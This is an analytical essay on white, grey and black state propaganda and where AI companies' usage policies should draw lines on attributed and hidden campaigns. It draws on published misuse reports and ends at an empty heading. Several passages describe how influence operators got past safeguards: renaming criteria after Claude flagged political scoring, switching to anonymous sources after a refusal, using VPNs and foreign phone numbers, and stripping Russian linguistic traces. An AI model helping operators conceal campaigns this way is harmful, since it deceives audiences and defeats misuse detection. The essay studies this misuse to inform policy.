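# Attributed and unattributed state persuasion: where AI usage policies should draw the line

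## White, grey and black propaganda, and what attribution means

A state persuasion campaign is an organised effort, by a government or on its behalf, to change what people believe and do, at home or abroad. Governments have used leaflets, radio stations, films and news agencies for this, and in the last few years they have added generative AI, software that produces text, images, voices and video on request. Companies that sell access to AI models have to decide which of these campaigns they will serve. The obvious candidate for a line is whether the audience knows that a state is speaking. Propaganda specialists have sorted material this way since the 1940s, and their labels (white, grey and black) are still in use.

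Suppose a foreign ministry uses an AI model to make a video about a border dispute and posts it on its official account, under its own name. A week later the same video appears on a website that calls itself a local newspaper in the neighbouring country, under the byline of an invented reporter. The website's viewers think they are watching local news, not a government arguing its own case. A campaign is attributed if its audience learns, in the same place it sees the message, that a state is behind it, as with the ministry's post. It is unattributed if its makers leave the source out or give a false one, as on the newspaper website.

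*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a fake local newspaper of this kind called "Malaysia Pulse". The site took articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets, including Xinhua, CGTN and Sputnik, removed the references to the state source and published them as independent Malaysian journalism. Anthropic linked the site to an Istanbul technology company that sold influence as a service, but reported no link to Moscow or Beijing.

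### What an AI company can see

An AI company's usage policy sets out what customers may do with its models. The wording varies between companies, and the rules have little effect unless someone can catch the people who break them. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, which helps enforce the rules, but refusals don't stop all misuse. An operator working for Russian interests in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator used anonymous sources instead. The same operator was using Claude to score articles by a radio station's staff, partly on their politics. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and continued.

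Developers train classifiers, programs separate from the model, to flag traffic that resembles a forbidden use. Investigators then examine the flagged accounts, look for related ones, compare their findings with public sources, and ban the accounts. Anthropic feeds the patterns from each investigation back into its detection systems. Outside tips also help. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, warned Anthropic about an operator in Kenya who had already caused trouble on OpenAI's platform, and researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner supplied the lead in the Central African case.

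A social network usually sees a campaign once its posts are circulating. An AI company can see it earlier, because people use the model to prepare plans, target lists, invented personas and first drafts. The users of three accounts that Anthropic tied to Iranian state propaganda bodies had produced doctrine manuals and target databases this way. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so they had signed up with foreign phone numbers and used VPNs to route their traffic through other countries. But they repeatedly told the model where they worked and what their jobs were.

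Anthropic depends on outside research and data from other platforms to learn what happens to material after publication. This makes rules based on attribution hard to apply, because the sponsor's name is added last. The same script could run on a ministry's page or in a fake newspaper, and when the customer requests it, nobody may have decided which. The company has to infer from the customer's other requests whether the sponsor will be named. Some customers make this easy. The Kenyan operator ordered tweets in batches of exactly fifty and told Claude to make them look like spontaneous comment from ordinary people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes users who told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic sign that they were Russian. A more careful operator, who asked only for a clean translation and added the false byline by hand, would leave much less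 evidence.

Companies that publish such cases usually also grade how far the campaign spread. They use the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. It has six categories:

- In Category One the material stays within one community on one platform.
- Category Two covers material that spreads between communities on one platform, or sits on several platforms without finding an audience beyond the campaign's own accounts.
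- Category Three means several platforms and real audiences on more than one of them.
- In Category Four the material crosses into other media, such as radio or the press.
- In Category Five celebrities or other prominent people pass it on.
- Category Six is for a campaign that brings about a policy response or some other concrete action, or a call to violence.

Anthropic put the Kenyan tweets in Category One and the Central African operation, whose scripts aired daily on a radio station in Bangui, in Category Four. The scale measures only how far a campaign spreads, so a campaign can reach Category Four without changing anybody's mind. Its grade also doesn't depend on whether its sponsor was open or hidden.

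### The three colours

The distinction between open and disguised propaganda grew out of the Second World War. Paul Linebarger, an American army major, set out an early version in *A Syllabus of Psychological Warfare* (1946), a provisional teaching aid that the War Department issued before it had an approved manual on the subject. He loosely described propaganda as "organized non-violent persuasion" and divided it into two kinds. White propaganda comes openly from a known source, official or otherwise. Black propaganda comes from "a concealed or falsified source". Linebarger's example is a radio station that claims to speak for a resistance movement but is run by one of the warring powers.

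One of Linebarger's examples shows how narrow the test is. In the First World War, the Americans dropped a leaflet that copied the German army's field postcard. A German soldier who surrendered could cross out the lines that did not apply and hand the card to the first American officer he met, and it would go to his family with the news that he was well and eating beef and white bread. Although the card looked German, Linebarger did not count it as black, because the Americans had not tried to hide its source or purpose. By the same definition, a ministry's video in the style of a local news bulletin would be white as long as the ministry's name stayed on it.

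His definitions do not include grey. An unsigned leaflet has a concealed source, so in 1946 it counted as black. Linebarger's textbook *Psychological Warfare* followed in 1948, as the Cold War was beginning, and in those years American practice came to treat unsigned material as a separate class. The US Defense Department's dictionary of military terms later gave the simplest form of the three definitions. The sponsor, or one of its accredited agencies, puts out white propaganda and acknowledges it. Grey propaganda does not identify any source. Black propaganda purports to come from someone other than its true source.

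The classic black propaganda operation was a series of British radio stations that pretended to be German. Sefton Delmer, a newspaper reporter who had grown up in Berlin, ran them for the Political Warfare Executive, Britain's secret wartime propaganda department. The first, Gustav Siegfried Eins, went on air in May 1941. Its speaker, known only as "the Chief", played a foul-mouthed, old-school Prussian officer who loved the army, abused Churchill, and raged at the corruption of Nazi party officials. A listener who stumbled on him would think he was overhearing a quarrel inside the German state. A later station, Soldatensender Calais, posed as a broadcaster for German troops. It played dance music and mixed invented items into largely accurate news.

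None of the Chief's arguments sounded British, by design. Linebarger had noticed the same approach in the black propaganda that German agents spread in Europe before and early in the war. It was Nazi propaganda only in the sense that the Nazis paid for it and expected to gain by it. It could even be anti-Nazi, if that inflamed a quarrel that served them, and many of the people who passed it on did not know its source. A reviewer at an AI company who looks for text that flatters a foreign government will therefore miss much black propaganda. Howard Becker, a sociologist who had served in the American wartime intelligence service, wrote an early academic article on this type of propaganda, "The Nature and Consequences of Black Propaganda" (1949).

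### Source and truth

A second tradition defines the colours by accuracy as well as source. Its best-known statement is in the standard American textbook on propaganda, by Garth Jowett and Victoria O'Donnell. In the 1999 edition, white propaganda has a correctly identified source and accurate information, while black propaganda has a false source and spreads lies and fabrications. The source of grey propaganda may or may not be correct, and its accuracy is uncertain. Other reference works define the colours by source alone. American Foreign Relations' encyclopedia entry *Propaganda* classifies messages by how far the sponsor conceals or acknowledges its part, and its example of white propaganda is the Voice of America, the US government's foreign broadcaster.

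The mixed version works only if open sponsors are honest and hidden ones lie. Delmer's troop station is a counterexample, because it told German soldiers many true things under a false flag. Open sponsors also lie. The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service, reports that in 2025 Russia's foreign intelligence agency, the SVR, published official statements alleging EU and NATO plots to destabilise Moldova, Serbia and Georgia, and it classes the claims as false or unsubstantiated (EEAS, 2026). Those statements are clearly white propaganda by source, but their content puts them with the forgeries.

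A government can lie about a source even while signing its own name. *What Is Propaganda* (O'Donnell and Jowett, 2018) gives the example of Myanmar after the cyclone of May 2008. The ruling generals kept foreign relief workers out while going ahead with a referendum meant to secure their hold on power. They handed out the donated food and medicine themselves, in boxes that bore their names and falsely presented them as the donors.

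This confusion causes practical problems for a company writing rules. If "black propaganda" means false claims from a false source, a ban on it would allow both an accurate campaign run through a fake newspaper and the ministry's signed lie. If it means either false claims or a false source, the ban covers two different wrongs, and a reviewer can't use it to tell a customer which one was the problem. Accuracy and source need separate rules. The colours are useful only for describing source, so from here on white, grey and black refer to source alone.

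Calling propaganda "white" means only that its source is correctly identified. It does not imply approval, since white propaganda can still be selective, slanted or cruel. O'Donnell and Jowett define propaganda as a deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions and behaviour so that the audience responds as the propagandist wants. They apply this definition to the Voice of America. Its Cold War broadcasts gave listeners behind the Iron Curtain information they badly wanted, and were also meant to win them over to the United States and to capitalism.

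### Grey is a range

White and black propaganda are fairly easy to recognise once the facts are known. Grey propaganda ranges from unsigned material to material whose source is an open secret, and it includes most of the difficult cases for a usage policy.

At one end of the range, propaganda names no source. Salisbury University's *The Colors of Propaganda*, an archive's online exhibit, shows a French-language anti-communist leaflet from 1940 that warns the French that their blood will redden the flag. Nothing on it identifies the producer. The archive classifies wartime leaflets like this one as "gray or black", which is reasonable because an unsigned leaflet may or may not be meant to pass as someone else's work.

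A little further along, the source is named, but the name tells the audience very little. "RT" and "CGTN" are the outlets' real names, but a viewer in Lima or Nairobi who sees one of those logos on a short clip may not know that RT belongs to the Russian state and CGTN to the Chinese state. Whether the logo counts as attribution depends on how much a logo can be expected to convey.

Front organisations present themselves as independent although a state runs or funds them. The Russian case that OpenAI published in August 2026 centred on the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel. Its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles under its experts' names and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some with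 the wrong author attached. One piece on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. This looks like black propaganda, but OpenAI also found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences. It could not establish how they were connected to the operators in Russia, or whether a Russian state body was paying for any of it. A front with real staff and a real office is grey as long as it hides only its funding, but using other people's names is black propaganda, and the same front can do both in one week.

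Some grey operations are open secrets. The British historians of intelligence Cormac and Aldrich (2018) call this "implausible deniability" in *Grey is the new black*. American thinking about covert action, or secret intervention abroad, rests on plausible deniability. A 1948 directive of the US National Security Council, NSC 10/2, called for operations in which American responsibility would be "not evident to unauthorized persons" and which the government could plausibly disown if they were discovered. Cormac and Aldrich object that this treats two questions as one, namely whether sponsorship is apparent to others and whether the sponsor acknowledges it. An operation is plausibly deniable if its sponsorship is neither apparent nor acknowledged, and implausibly deniable if it is apparent but unacknowledged. They place much of the Cold War record in the second category. For example, American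 newspapers wrote about the CIA's training camps for Cuban exiles before the 1961 Bay of Pigs landing, and critics at the time regularly pointed to the black radio stations of both sides.

In 1964, a British government committee distinguished "untraceable" operations, where Britain's hand "at best will not even be suspected and at worst cannot be proved", from "deniable" ones. In deniable operations, the evidence might well point to Britain, but ministers judged that they could get away with denying involvement in Parliament or at the United Nations.

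Leaders keep up such denials partly because an open secret lets a government show a rival that it is serious without forcing the rival to retaliate. President Nasser of Egypt knew who was working against him in Yemen in the 1960s, and sent the leaders of the British operation a Christmas card. Denials also sow confusion, even when they are unconvincing. Despite ample evidence that Russian forces were active in Ukraine, western news organisations followed their normal rules of fairness and reported Moscow's flat denials. De Buchet (2025), in *Crisis of Secrecy*, finds the same method in the Kremlin's more recent physical operations against NATO countries, which Russia does not acknowledge even though they are identifiable.

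Most of this evidence concerns armed operations and needs adjusting before it is applied to persuasion. In Yemen, the audience that mattered was Nasser, who knew the secret, whereas propaganda is usually aimed at people who do not. Cormac and Aldrich insist that covert action has several audiences, each of which may know a different amount. So a fake newspaper remains unattributed for its readers even if every intelligence service in Europe and every journalist who covers the subject could name the ministry behind it. But an AI company that could have learned the sponsor's identity from a newspaper archive cannot easily claim ignorance.

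The European External Action Service (EEAS) reports every year on foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), the EU's term for deliberate and coordinated manipulation of public debate from abroad. EEAS (2025) mapped the network of outlets and accounts used for it by mainly Russia, but also China. The 2026 edition sorts these channels into four grades and gives each grade's share of the roughly 3,000 channels that appeared most often in 2025 incidents.

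| Grade | Tie to the state | Share of channels |
|---|---|---|
| Official state channels | The state speaks in its own name | 2.5% |
| State-controlled outlets | Media under open state control | 7% |
| State-linked channels | Covert, with a link that investigators have established | 4.5% |
| State-aligned channels | Covert, working in step with the state's networks, with no established link | 86% |

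The service counts the top two grades as overt and the bottom two as covert, so by its figures more than nine in ten channels are covert. That share is uncertain because the service does not monitor every region or language, and 88% of the posts and other items it logged came from X, partly because X is easier to get data from than its competitors. The 86% is even less certain because it counts channels that behave like part of a Russian or Chinese network but that nobody has tied to one. Some may belong to people who simply agree with Moscow.

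Grades also differ from colours because a grade reflects what investigators can show about a channel, while a colour depends on what the audience can see. The two usually agree, but they can differ when a viewer does not know that an outlet is state-controlled. The EU's scale still counts the outlet as overt because its ownership is public. A message can also change colour without the state changing its wording. The 2026 report describes material from the state broadcaster CGTN that passed through intermediary websites until its origin was no longer visible. This is laundering, and the fake Malaysian newspaper did the same with CGTN articles.

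### Four things people call attribution

Much of the muddle in arguments about AI and propaganda comes from one word doing four jobs.

Attribution, in the sense that separates white propaganda from grey and black, means telling the audience who the sponsor is, and doing so where they see or hear the message. A line at the foot of a ministry's video does this, but a funding statement three clicks away on another website probably does not.

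Investigators use "attribution" for their own findings about who is behind a campaign. This forensic attribution comes in degrees. OpenAI judged that its banned accounts "very likely" originated in Russia. Part of the evidence about the institute's website was an article on German politics that mentioned "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and Germans had nicknamed a recent government the traffic-light coalition, so the text had evidently been machine-translated. Clues like that take time to find, and often there are none. Of the 540 incidents that the EU service examined for 2025, it attributed 29% to Russia and 6% to China and left 65% unattributed. Even a firm finding usually comes too late for the audience. The campaign was unattributed for people who read the institute's posts in the spring of 2026, because OpenAI's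 report did not come out until August.

An AI label discloses that a machine made the content, which is different from disclosing who sponsored it. The two are easy to confuse because both are short notices that make viewers more wary. Anthropic describes operators aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition movement who generated talking faces, styled them as ordinary Iranians and concealed that they were synthetic. With an AI label, viewers would have known that the speakers were not real people, but not whose words they were reading. Conversely, when a ministry signs an AI-generated video but omits the label, viewers know who is speaking but may think the footage is genuine. AI labels would also not apply to most incidents. The EU service found signs of AI in 147 of its 540 incidents for 2025, which is just over a quarter, up from 41 incidents the year before.

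The last sense concerns the AI company and not the public. A customer can tell the company who it is, or can hide behind a VPN, a borrowed phone number or a reseller. The company's knowledge and the audience's knowledge vary independently, which gives four combinations:

| | The company knows who its customer is | The company does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **The audience knows the sponsor** | A foreign ministry, with an account in its own name, makes a video and posts it on its official channel (invented example) | An employee of a Russian state broadcaster conceals that job from Anthropic and has Claude write captions and voiceovers for broadcast |
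| **The audience does not know the sponsor** | An army with a contract has a model write articles for news sites that never mention the army (invented example) | Users in Russia reach ChatGPT through VPNs to promote the International Burke Institute |

Viewers of the state broadcaster's channel can see who runs it, so a policy that considered only whether viewers know the source would allow the captions. Anthropic banned the account anyway, along with three others that supplied content to Russian state media. Concealment from the company may justify a ban on its own, but a rule against it concerns honest dealing between a business and its customers and protects viewers only indirectly.

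The army in the lower left cell is invented, but military interest in using AI for information campaigns is real. CSIAC's *Artificial Intelligence as a Force Multiplier in U.S. Military Information Campaigns*, an article from a US Defense Department information centre, argues that American forces must adopt AI for these campaigns. It describes an exercise in Virginia, on a simulated internet, in which the team playing the adversary used AI-written comments to fake grassroots support. The team was imitating an enemy, so the exercise is no evidence that American forces do this to real audiences. But a government customer of this sort would have no need to hide its identity from its supplier, so a company that relied on identity checks would find no problem.

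Identity checks have a further weakness because the customer and the sponsor are often different, though the table treats them as the same. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites, with at least 8,913 articles in some twenty languages, to a French digital advertising agency called LKM Company. The sites took different political sides in different countries, apparently according to who was paying. The 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo typically backed that country's government, including in its tensions with Rwanda. Anthropic found no evidence that any government had directed the work and could not confirm who had commissioned it. If Anthropic had asked LKM for its registration papers at the outset, it would have learned its customer's name and address but nothing about the sponsor.

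## The argument for drawing the line at a hidden sponsor

An AI company that wanted a single rule for state persuasion could forbid unattributed campaigns and permit attributed ones. The best case for doing so has five premises:

1. People judge a message partly by who sends it.
2. A government that hides its part in a message takes that judgement away from its audience, and so deceives them.
3. When a government speaks openly, others can answer it and hold it to account.
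4. A rule against hiding the sponsor is neutral between governments and between viewpoints.
5. An AI company can apply such a rule.

Premises 1 and 2 are the reasons to forbid hidden campaigns, and premise 3 is the reason to permit open ones. Premises 4 and 5 are about the enforcer, a private business with customers in many countries and no mandate to take sides between those countries.

### Why the sender matters

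Much of what governments want people to believe is testimony. If a website reports that coastguards fired on a fishing boat, a reader ashore cannot check. She has to decide whether to trust the source, so it matters whether that source is a local reporter or a press officer for the country that claims the fishing ground. *Polistemics* (2026), a paper on language models as go-betweens in politics, applies this point to democracy. It argues that votes express beliefs, so citizens have no real political agency if outsiders can manipulate what they believe.

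Readers can weigh an argument, unlike testimony, without knowing who made it, and knowing may even distort their judgment. The US Supreme Court noted in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) that law professors often mark exam papers without seeing the names, and that their marks may be more reliable for it. But most propaganda mixes argument with factual claims that the audience cannot check, so it is still reasonable to want to know the sponsor. This premise is stronger for a news report than for an essay on tariffs. It does not depend on how far people change their minds when they learn the sponsor, which is a question for experiments.

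### Leaving out a name and giving a false one

An unsigned message is harder to condemn than a false byline, which plainly deceives people. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney 2024) sets out the traditional definition of deception, which is intending to give someone a belief that you think is false. An unsigned leaflet may not meet this definition, because it need not give its reader any belief about who wrote it.

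The US Supreme Court has also defended anonymous speech. In April 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax at a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio. Some carried her name, and others were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio required a name and address on campaign literature, and the state's elections commission fined her $100. The Court struck the law down by seven votes to two. Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, called anonymous pamphleteering "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent". His best-known example was the Federalist Papers, which James Madison, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay signed "Publius" when they urged Americans to ratify the Constitution. Stevens answered the concern about deceit by quoting a New York court, which had said that readers can see that a leaflet is anonymous and judge it accordingly.

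Stevens's reasons for protecting anonymity do not carry over easily to governments. Anonymity protects an unpopular person from retaliation by her neighbours, but a foreign ministry faces little risk of that kind. Anonymity also stops readers from prejudging a message because they dislike its author. But a reader who is wary of a government's account of its own border dispute is allowing for the government's interest, as she would with a salesman, rather than showing prejudice. Stevens observed that the name of a private citizen she has never heard of tells her almost nothing. That point does not apply to a name like "Ministry of Foreign Affairs", which tells her a good deal. Justice Ginsburg agreed with the result but wrote separately that a state might still require disclosure "in other, larger circumstances".

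Publius is a harder case than Mrs McIntyre. Jay was the country's secretary for foreign affairs and Madison sat in its Congress when they wrote their essays, so neither was a weak speaker. But they wrote on their own behalf in a domestic debate, without a commission from any government.

A few governments can make a better case for anonymity. Some are much weaker than the state whose public they are addressing. Sometimes anonymity protects the audience, because someone the police catch with a leaflet signed by a foreign ministry may be in more danger than someone caught with an unsigned one. Cases like these might justify an exception, but not a general right of states to speak anonymously.

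The claim that readers can see when a message is anonymous comes from a case about paper handbills. Online, an anonymous message seldom looks anonymous. A post under the masthead "Malaysia Pulse" seems to have an author, and so does a comment beside a first name and a holiday photograph. Readers assume an ordinary local person wrote it, though nobody has told them so.

Premise 2 therefore treats two claims as one. Giving a false source deceives people, while leaving the source out withholds information they could use and deceives them only when the setting leads them to assume an ordinary author. With that amendment, the premise still covers fake newspapers, invented commenters and much grey material, but not a leaflet that gives no indication of its source.

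The philosophical literature on manipulation offers another way to support the premise, since a hidden sponsor can wrong people without telling them anything false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) reviews the main accounts. In one influential account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Critics reply that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative but obvious. Radim Belohrad argues instead that manipulators hide their intentions, which always differ from the ones they project. His account fits the fake newspaper better, because its readers may well know that somebody wants to influence them but are wrong about who, and so about why.

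*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) separates harm in the outcome of persuasion from harm in the process. It rates deception and lack of transparency high in process harm because they "always circumvent" people's rational decision-making. "Always" is too strong, since a person can reason well about an unsigned argument. But the distinction is useful because it lets us say that a hidden campaign can wrong people even if they end up believing something true.

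### Answering a government

When a ministry posts under its own name, neighboring governments can reply, reporters can question the minister, and the audience can remember next time who told them what. Justice Scalia, dissenting in the Ohio case, thought that people who have to sign a document are much less likely to lie in it. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) applies a similar idea to what it calls cyborg propaganda, in which real people post messages that a central system helps to write and coordinate. One of its four conditions for such systems is that whoever runs them must be identifiable and must disclose as much as any other political actor who spends the same amount.

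But governments also lie and incite under their own names. In March 1992 Radio Rwanda, the state station, repeatedly broadcast a false warning, supposedly from a human rights group in Nairobi, that Tutsi were planning to murder Hutu politicians. Hundreds of Tutsi died in the massacres that followed in the Bugesera region. Listeners had been misled about where the warning came from, but they knew the station belonged to the state. Ferdinand Nahimana, the official responsible for the station, was held to account only after the massacres. He lost his post that year, but he then helped to found RTLM, the private station that urged on the genocide of 1994.

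The premise gives an AI company a weak reason to help with open lies, because it shows only that they are better than hidden ones. A defender can fairly make that comparison, since the same lie would have been even harder to answer if its source had been untraceable.

Open persuasion can also be manipulative without being false. Tarsney thinks manipulation doesn't require secrecy, because advertisements and political messages can manipulate people who know what they are looking at. In *Precis of How Propaganda Works*, the philosopher Jason Stanley (2016) is most concerned with undermining propaganda, which he defines as an argument that uses an ideal to pursue a goal that tends to undermine that ideal. The definition doesn't mention the source. His example is the American slave states' appeal to freedom when they seceded. Similarly, a ministry could sign an entirely accurate video that invoked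 a minority's rights to win support for an annexation that would end those rights.

Stanley thinks disguise can even serve a good end. The Broadway show *Shuffle Along* (1921), written and performed by Black artists, attracted white audiences with familiar stereotypes, then used its jazz to show them the humanity those stereotypes denied. He classes this as "undermining propaganda" too, but in the service of democracy.

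An AI company could hardly enforce Stanley's definition, because a reviewer would have to determine each government's real aims. Leiter and Leiter, in *Not Your Grandfather's Propaganda*, warn that he does not use "propaganda" in its familiar senses, and *Propaganda about Propaganda* (2017) finds his definitions contradictory and his theory both too broad and too narrow. Still, his examples are evidence against the idea that naming the sponsor makes a campaign acceptable.

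Generative AI raises a difficulty that leaflets and radio did not. A ministry could run ten million private conversations, each tailored to one person and labeled with the ministry's name. A neighboring government cannot answer a message that only one person has seen, and a reporter cannot ask the minister about it. So the premise that open speech can be answered holds only for speech that is also public, and naming the sponsor does not by itself make a message public.

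### Neutral between governments

Under a rule about concealment, the company does not have to decide who is right in a dispute, which it is badly placed to do. A reviewer needs to know only whether the audience will know who is speaking, not who owns the disputed fishing ground. A rule based on whether a campaign was good for its audience would require the company to judge what is good for them. Tarsney argues that letting AI systems mislead people for their own good would in effect mean optimising the systems to promote the beliefs and values of their developers or regulators. For a company with customers on both sides of a dispute, avoiding this is probably the most persuasive argument for the concealment rule.

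The rule would not affect all governments equally, however. A state with a well-known international broadcaster can put its name on everything it publishes and still reach a large audience. A small state with no broadcaster may feel that it can reach an audience only through someone else's outlet. A state that the audience dislikes also loses more by disclosing its role. The Supreme Court partly acknowledged this when it said that disclosure rules arguably weigh more heavily on advocates of unpopular causes.

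Part of this complaint fails. People who discount a message because of who sent it are using the judgement that the rule protects, so a government that loses influence by signing has not lost an advantage it was entitled to. The part about broadcasters is stronger, but signing is free, and cheap AI video and translation help a small foreign ministry more than a rich one that could already afford studios. Like most rules, this one can require the same of every government and still affect them unequally.

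Uneven enforcement seems the more serious threat. During the ratification debates, some newspapers that supported the American Constitution refused to print unsigned essays against it, saying that foreign agents might have written them. Modern rules on hidden sponsors address almost the same worry. But the newspapers applied their policy to only one side, and Scalia, who otherwise had little sympathy for anonymity in elections, granted that the Constitution's opponents had a point. An AI company would repeat this uneven enforcement if it looked harder for hidden campaigns by its own government's rivals than for those by its allies.

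### Seeing the missing name

Scalia also argued that a signing rule is easier to enforce than a ban on lies. Anyone can see that a leaflet has no name on it, whereas showing that it is false takes work. He was right about leaflets, and a social network has the same advantage when it can look at a finished post. An AI company has little of that advantage because it usually works on a text before the text has a byline.

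But rules against falsehood are just as hard to apply at that stage, since a reviewer reading a draft about an incident at sea knows no more about what happened than any other reader. The premise is best read as the modest claim that a company can apply the rule when a customer's requests reveal the concealment, as the Kenyan operator's did, and can require government customers to agree to sign what they publish.

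### A true message and a false one

Two invented cases show what a rule on concealment would do if it were the only rule.

In the first case, cholera has reached the wells of a province whose government denies there is an outbreak. The health ministry of a neighboring country has tested the water and found cholera. Because people in the province distrust that country, the ministry asks an AI company's model to write warnings in the local dialect telling them to boil their water, and sends the warnings out unsigned. Everything in them is true, and following the advice will save lives.

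In the second case, a defence ministry publishes a false story that enemy soldiers burned a school with the children inside. It posts the story on its own website, under the minister's name. Some readers will believe it because a minister signed it, and a few may seek revenge.

A company whose only rule was about concealment would refuse the cholera warning and write the atrocity story, a result almost nobody would accept. Tarsney always defines deception relative to a question, which helps explain why the rule fails. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move a person's belief away from the one she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, where she has all the publicly available information and enough time to think.

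Suppose a villager puts the chance that her well is contaminated at 20%, and would put it at 90% if she had seen all the evidence and thought it over. The warning moves her to 85%, so it is not deceptive about the well. If the ministry signs the warning with the name of her local clinic, she becomes nearly certain that the clinic wrote it, so the same text is deceptive about who is speaking. Readers of the atrocity story are right about who is speaking but wrong about the school. A message can therefore mislead people about either its subject or its source while being honest about the other.

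The definition is less useful for the unsigned warning. Tarsney counts only publicly available information, so if nobody has published the sponsor's identity, the villager would not learn it even under Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions. The warning would then pass a test that it would have failed if the secret had got out, which is an odd result for anyone who thinks the secrecy is what makes the warning wrong.

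The company must decide whether the good the cholera warning would do can justify leaving it unsigned. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) notes that persuasion for good ends, such as healthier behaviour, may still use manipulative means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong on balance, and few think that a benefit to the target removes the objection altogether. A common middle view is that manipulation usually counts against an act, but a great enough good can outweigh it. On that view, the ministry should first look for an honest route, such as finding a doctor in the province who is willing to test the water and publish her own results. If there is no such doctor and people are dying, it is hard to believe that sending the unsigned warning would be wrong.

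Unlike the ministry, the company has not tested the water. It has only a customer's word that the wells are poisoned and that secrecy will save lives, and operators with worse motives would soon learn to tell the same story. That is a respectable reason for a company to refuse covert work as a general policy, even though the policy will sometimes be wrong, and to allow narrow exceptions in emergencies when someone independent can confirm the facts.

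Writing the atrocity story has no comparable defence. The five premises support forbidding unattributed campaigns, but they show at most that an attributed campaign has passed one test. To refuse the story, a company also needs a rule against falsehood or incitement that covers ministries that sign their work.

### Two rival views

Some people would reject the line altogether, on the view that the scale of AI persuasion by states makes it objectionable whether or not they sign it. Tarsney gives most of the reasons for this view without drawing the conclusion. People put up with selective advertising and slanted speeches partly because persuaders and audiences have roughly equal abilities, which limits how much anyone can gain from them. AI systems may upset that balance with huge quantities of personalised material that contains no outright falsehood. Nor can anyone rely on rival persuaders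 to cancel each other out, since one side may get a better system a few months early. Luciano Floridi calls this prospect "hypersuasion", influence that is overpowering and cheap. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) adds that the technology concentrates power in the hands of those who control it.

None of these writers asks for a ban on state persuasion. Tarsney wants much more disclosure, including the model, prompt and unedited output behind each piece of content, as well as AI systems that add missing context to misleading statements. The 2026 paper endorses a proposal by Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali to keep language models at arm's length from formal democratic processes while using them to strengthen informal public debate. Their restraint is sensible, because the argument from scale alone would count as much against a signed vaccination campaign as against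 a signed war video, and it applies to companies and political parties as much as to governments. It also rests on an assumption about how persuasive the systems are. Francesco Salvi and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, was more persuasive than human opponents, as *When Agents Persuade* (2026) reports, but that does not make it irresistible. The argument is strongest against the ten million private conversations, where nobody else can see what the government is saying.

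On the opposite view, only falsehood and harm matter, not the source. This view has good legal precedent. In the Ohio case, the Supreme Court repeated an earlier statement that the worth of speech for informing the public "does not depend upon the identity of its source". The nearest proposal for AI, which Tarsney discusses, came from Owain Evans and colleagues in 2021. They would require AI systems to be truthful, and in particular to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that a system should have recognised as likely to be false. They don't claim that this would stop every kind of deception. The philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, and that wrongful manipulative acts are wrong because they infringe some other right.

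A company that followed this view would write the cholera warning and refuse the atrocity story, which is what most people would want. It would do worse with the most common kind of propaganda, which misleads by selecting which facts to present. Tarsney gives the example of a news channel that constantly airs true reports of crimes by members of one group, until viewers believe that the group is unusually criminal. A reviewer checking for falsehoods would approve every report. If a foreign government were choosing the reports, its name would be the best clue viewers could have to why they were seeing only these crimes.

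The two camps also partly agree, because a false byline is itself a falsehood. Ohio's election code treated it as one, forbidding campaigners to "falsely identify the source of a statement". That ban was separate from the signing rule that the Court struck down, and the Court did not rule on it. Anyone who cares only about falsehood therefore has a reason to forbid fake newspapers and invented commenters. The remaining disagreement is about governments that don't lie about who they are but let the audience make its own assumptions.

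## The American record: the USIA, the CIA and unattributed material

From 1953 to 1999 the United States Information Agency (USIA) worked to persuade foreigners in America's name. It ran libraries, exhibitions, film shows and the Voice of America, and American Heritage's *Officially Propagating America's Story* puts its reach at more than 150 countries. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) handled the hidden persuasion, through an office for covert operations created in 1948. On paper, this division would suit an AI company, which could sell to the USIA, refuse the CIA, and rely on the government's own structure to separate attributed from unattributed work.

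In practice the two sides overlapped. In October 1962, during the missile crisis, the officials who supervised covert action against Cuba discussed what agent teams sent to the island could do. They recommended asking the State Department, the Pentagon and USIA what intelligence each needed, and all three replied, according to the State Department's *December 1960–November 1963*, a published volume of official documents. USIA, the open information agency, was thus helping to set the intelligence requirements for covert agents.

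The best account of how officials thought about the division comes from the President's Committee on International Information Activities, which Eisenhower appointed in his first week in office. It is usually called the Jackson Committee, after its chairman, William H. Jackson, a former deputy director of the CIA. Its *Report to the President* (1953), then top secret, sorts American radio stations into white, grey and black. The white stations were the Voice of America and RIAS, an American station in Berlin. The grey ones, Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberation (later Radio Liberty), had private American committees as their public sponsors but secretly took government money. The black stations, which the CIA supported, claimed to speak for groups inside the Soviet satellite countries.

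The committee wanted white stations to broadcast only what the government was willing to answer for, and grey or black stations to carry the rest. The Voice of America was to give Soviet listeners factual news, with "restraint and dignity", and leave political warfare to Radio Liberation. RIAS could be more aggressive because Berliners felt it was theirs. The sober material given to the Voice of America is decent evidence that a government behaves better when it broadcasts under its own name, though the plan also left unattributed stations to carry whatever the government did not want to defend.

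### When to use the American name

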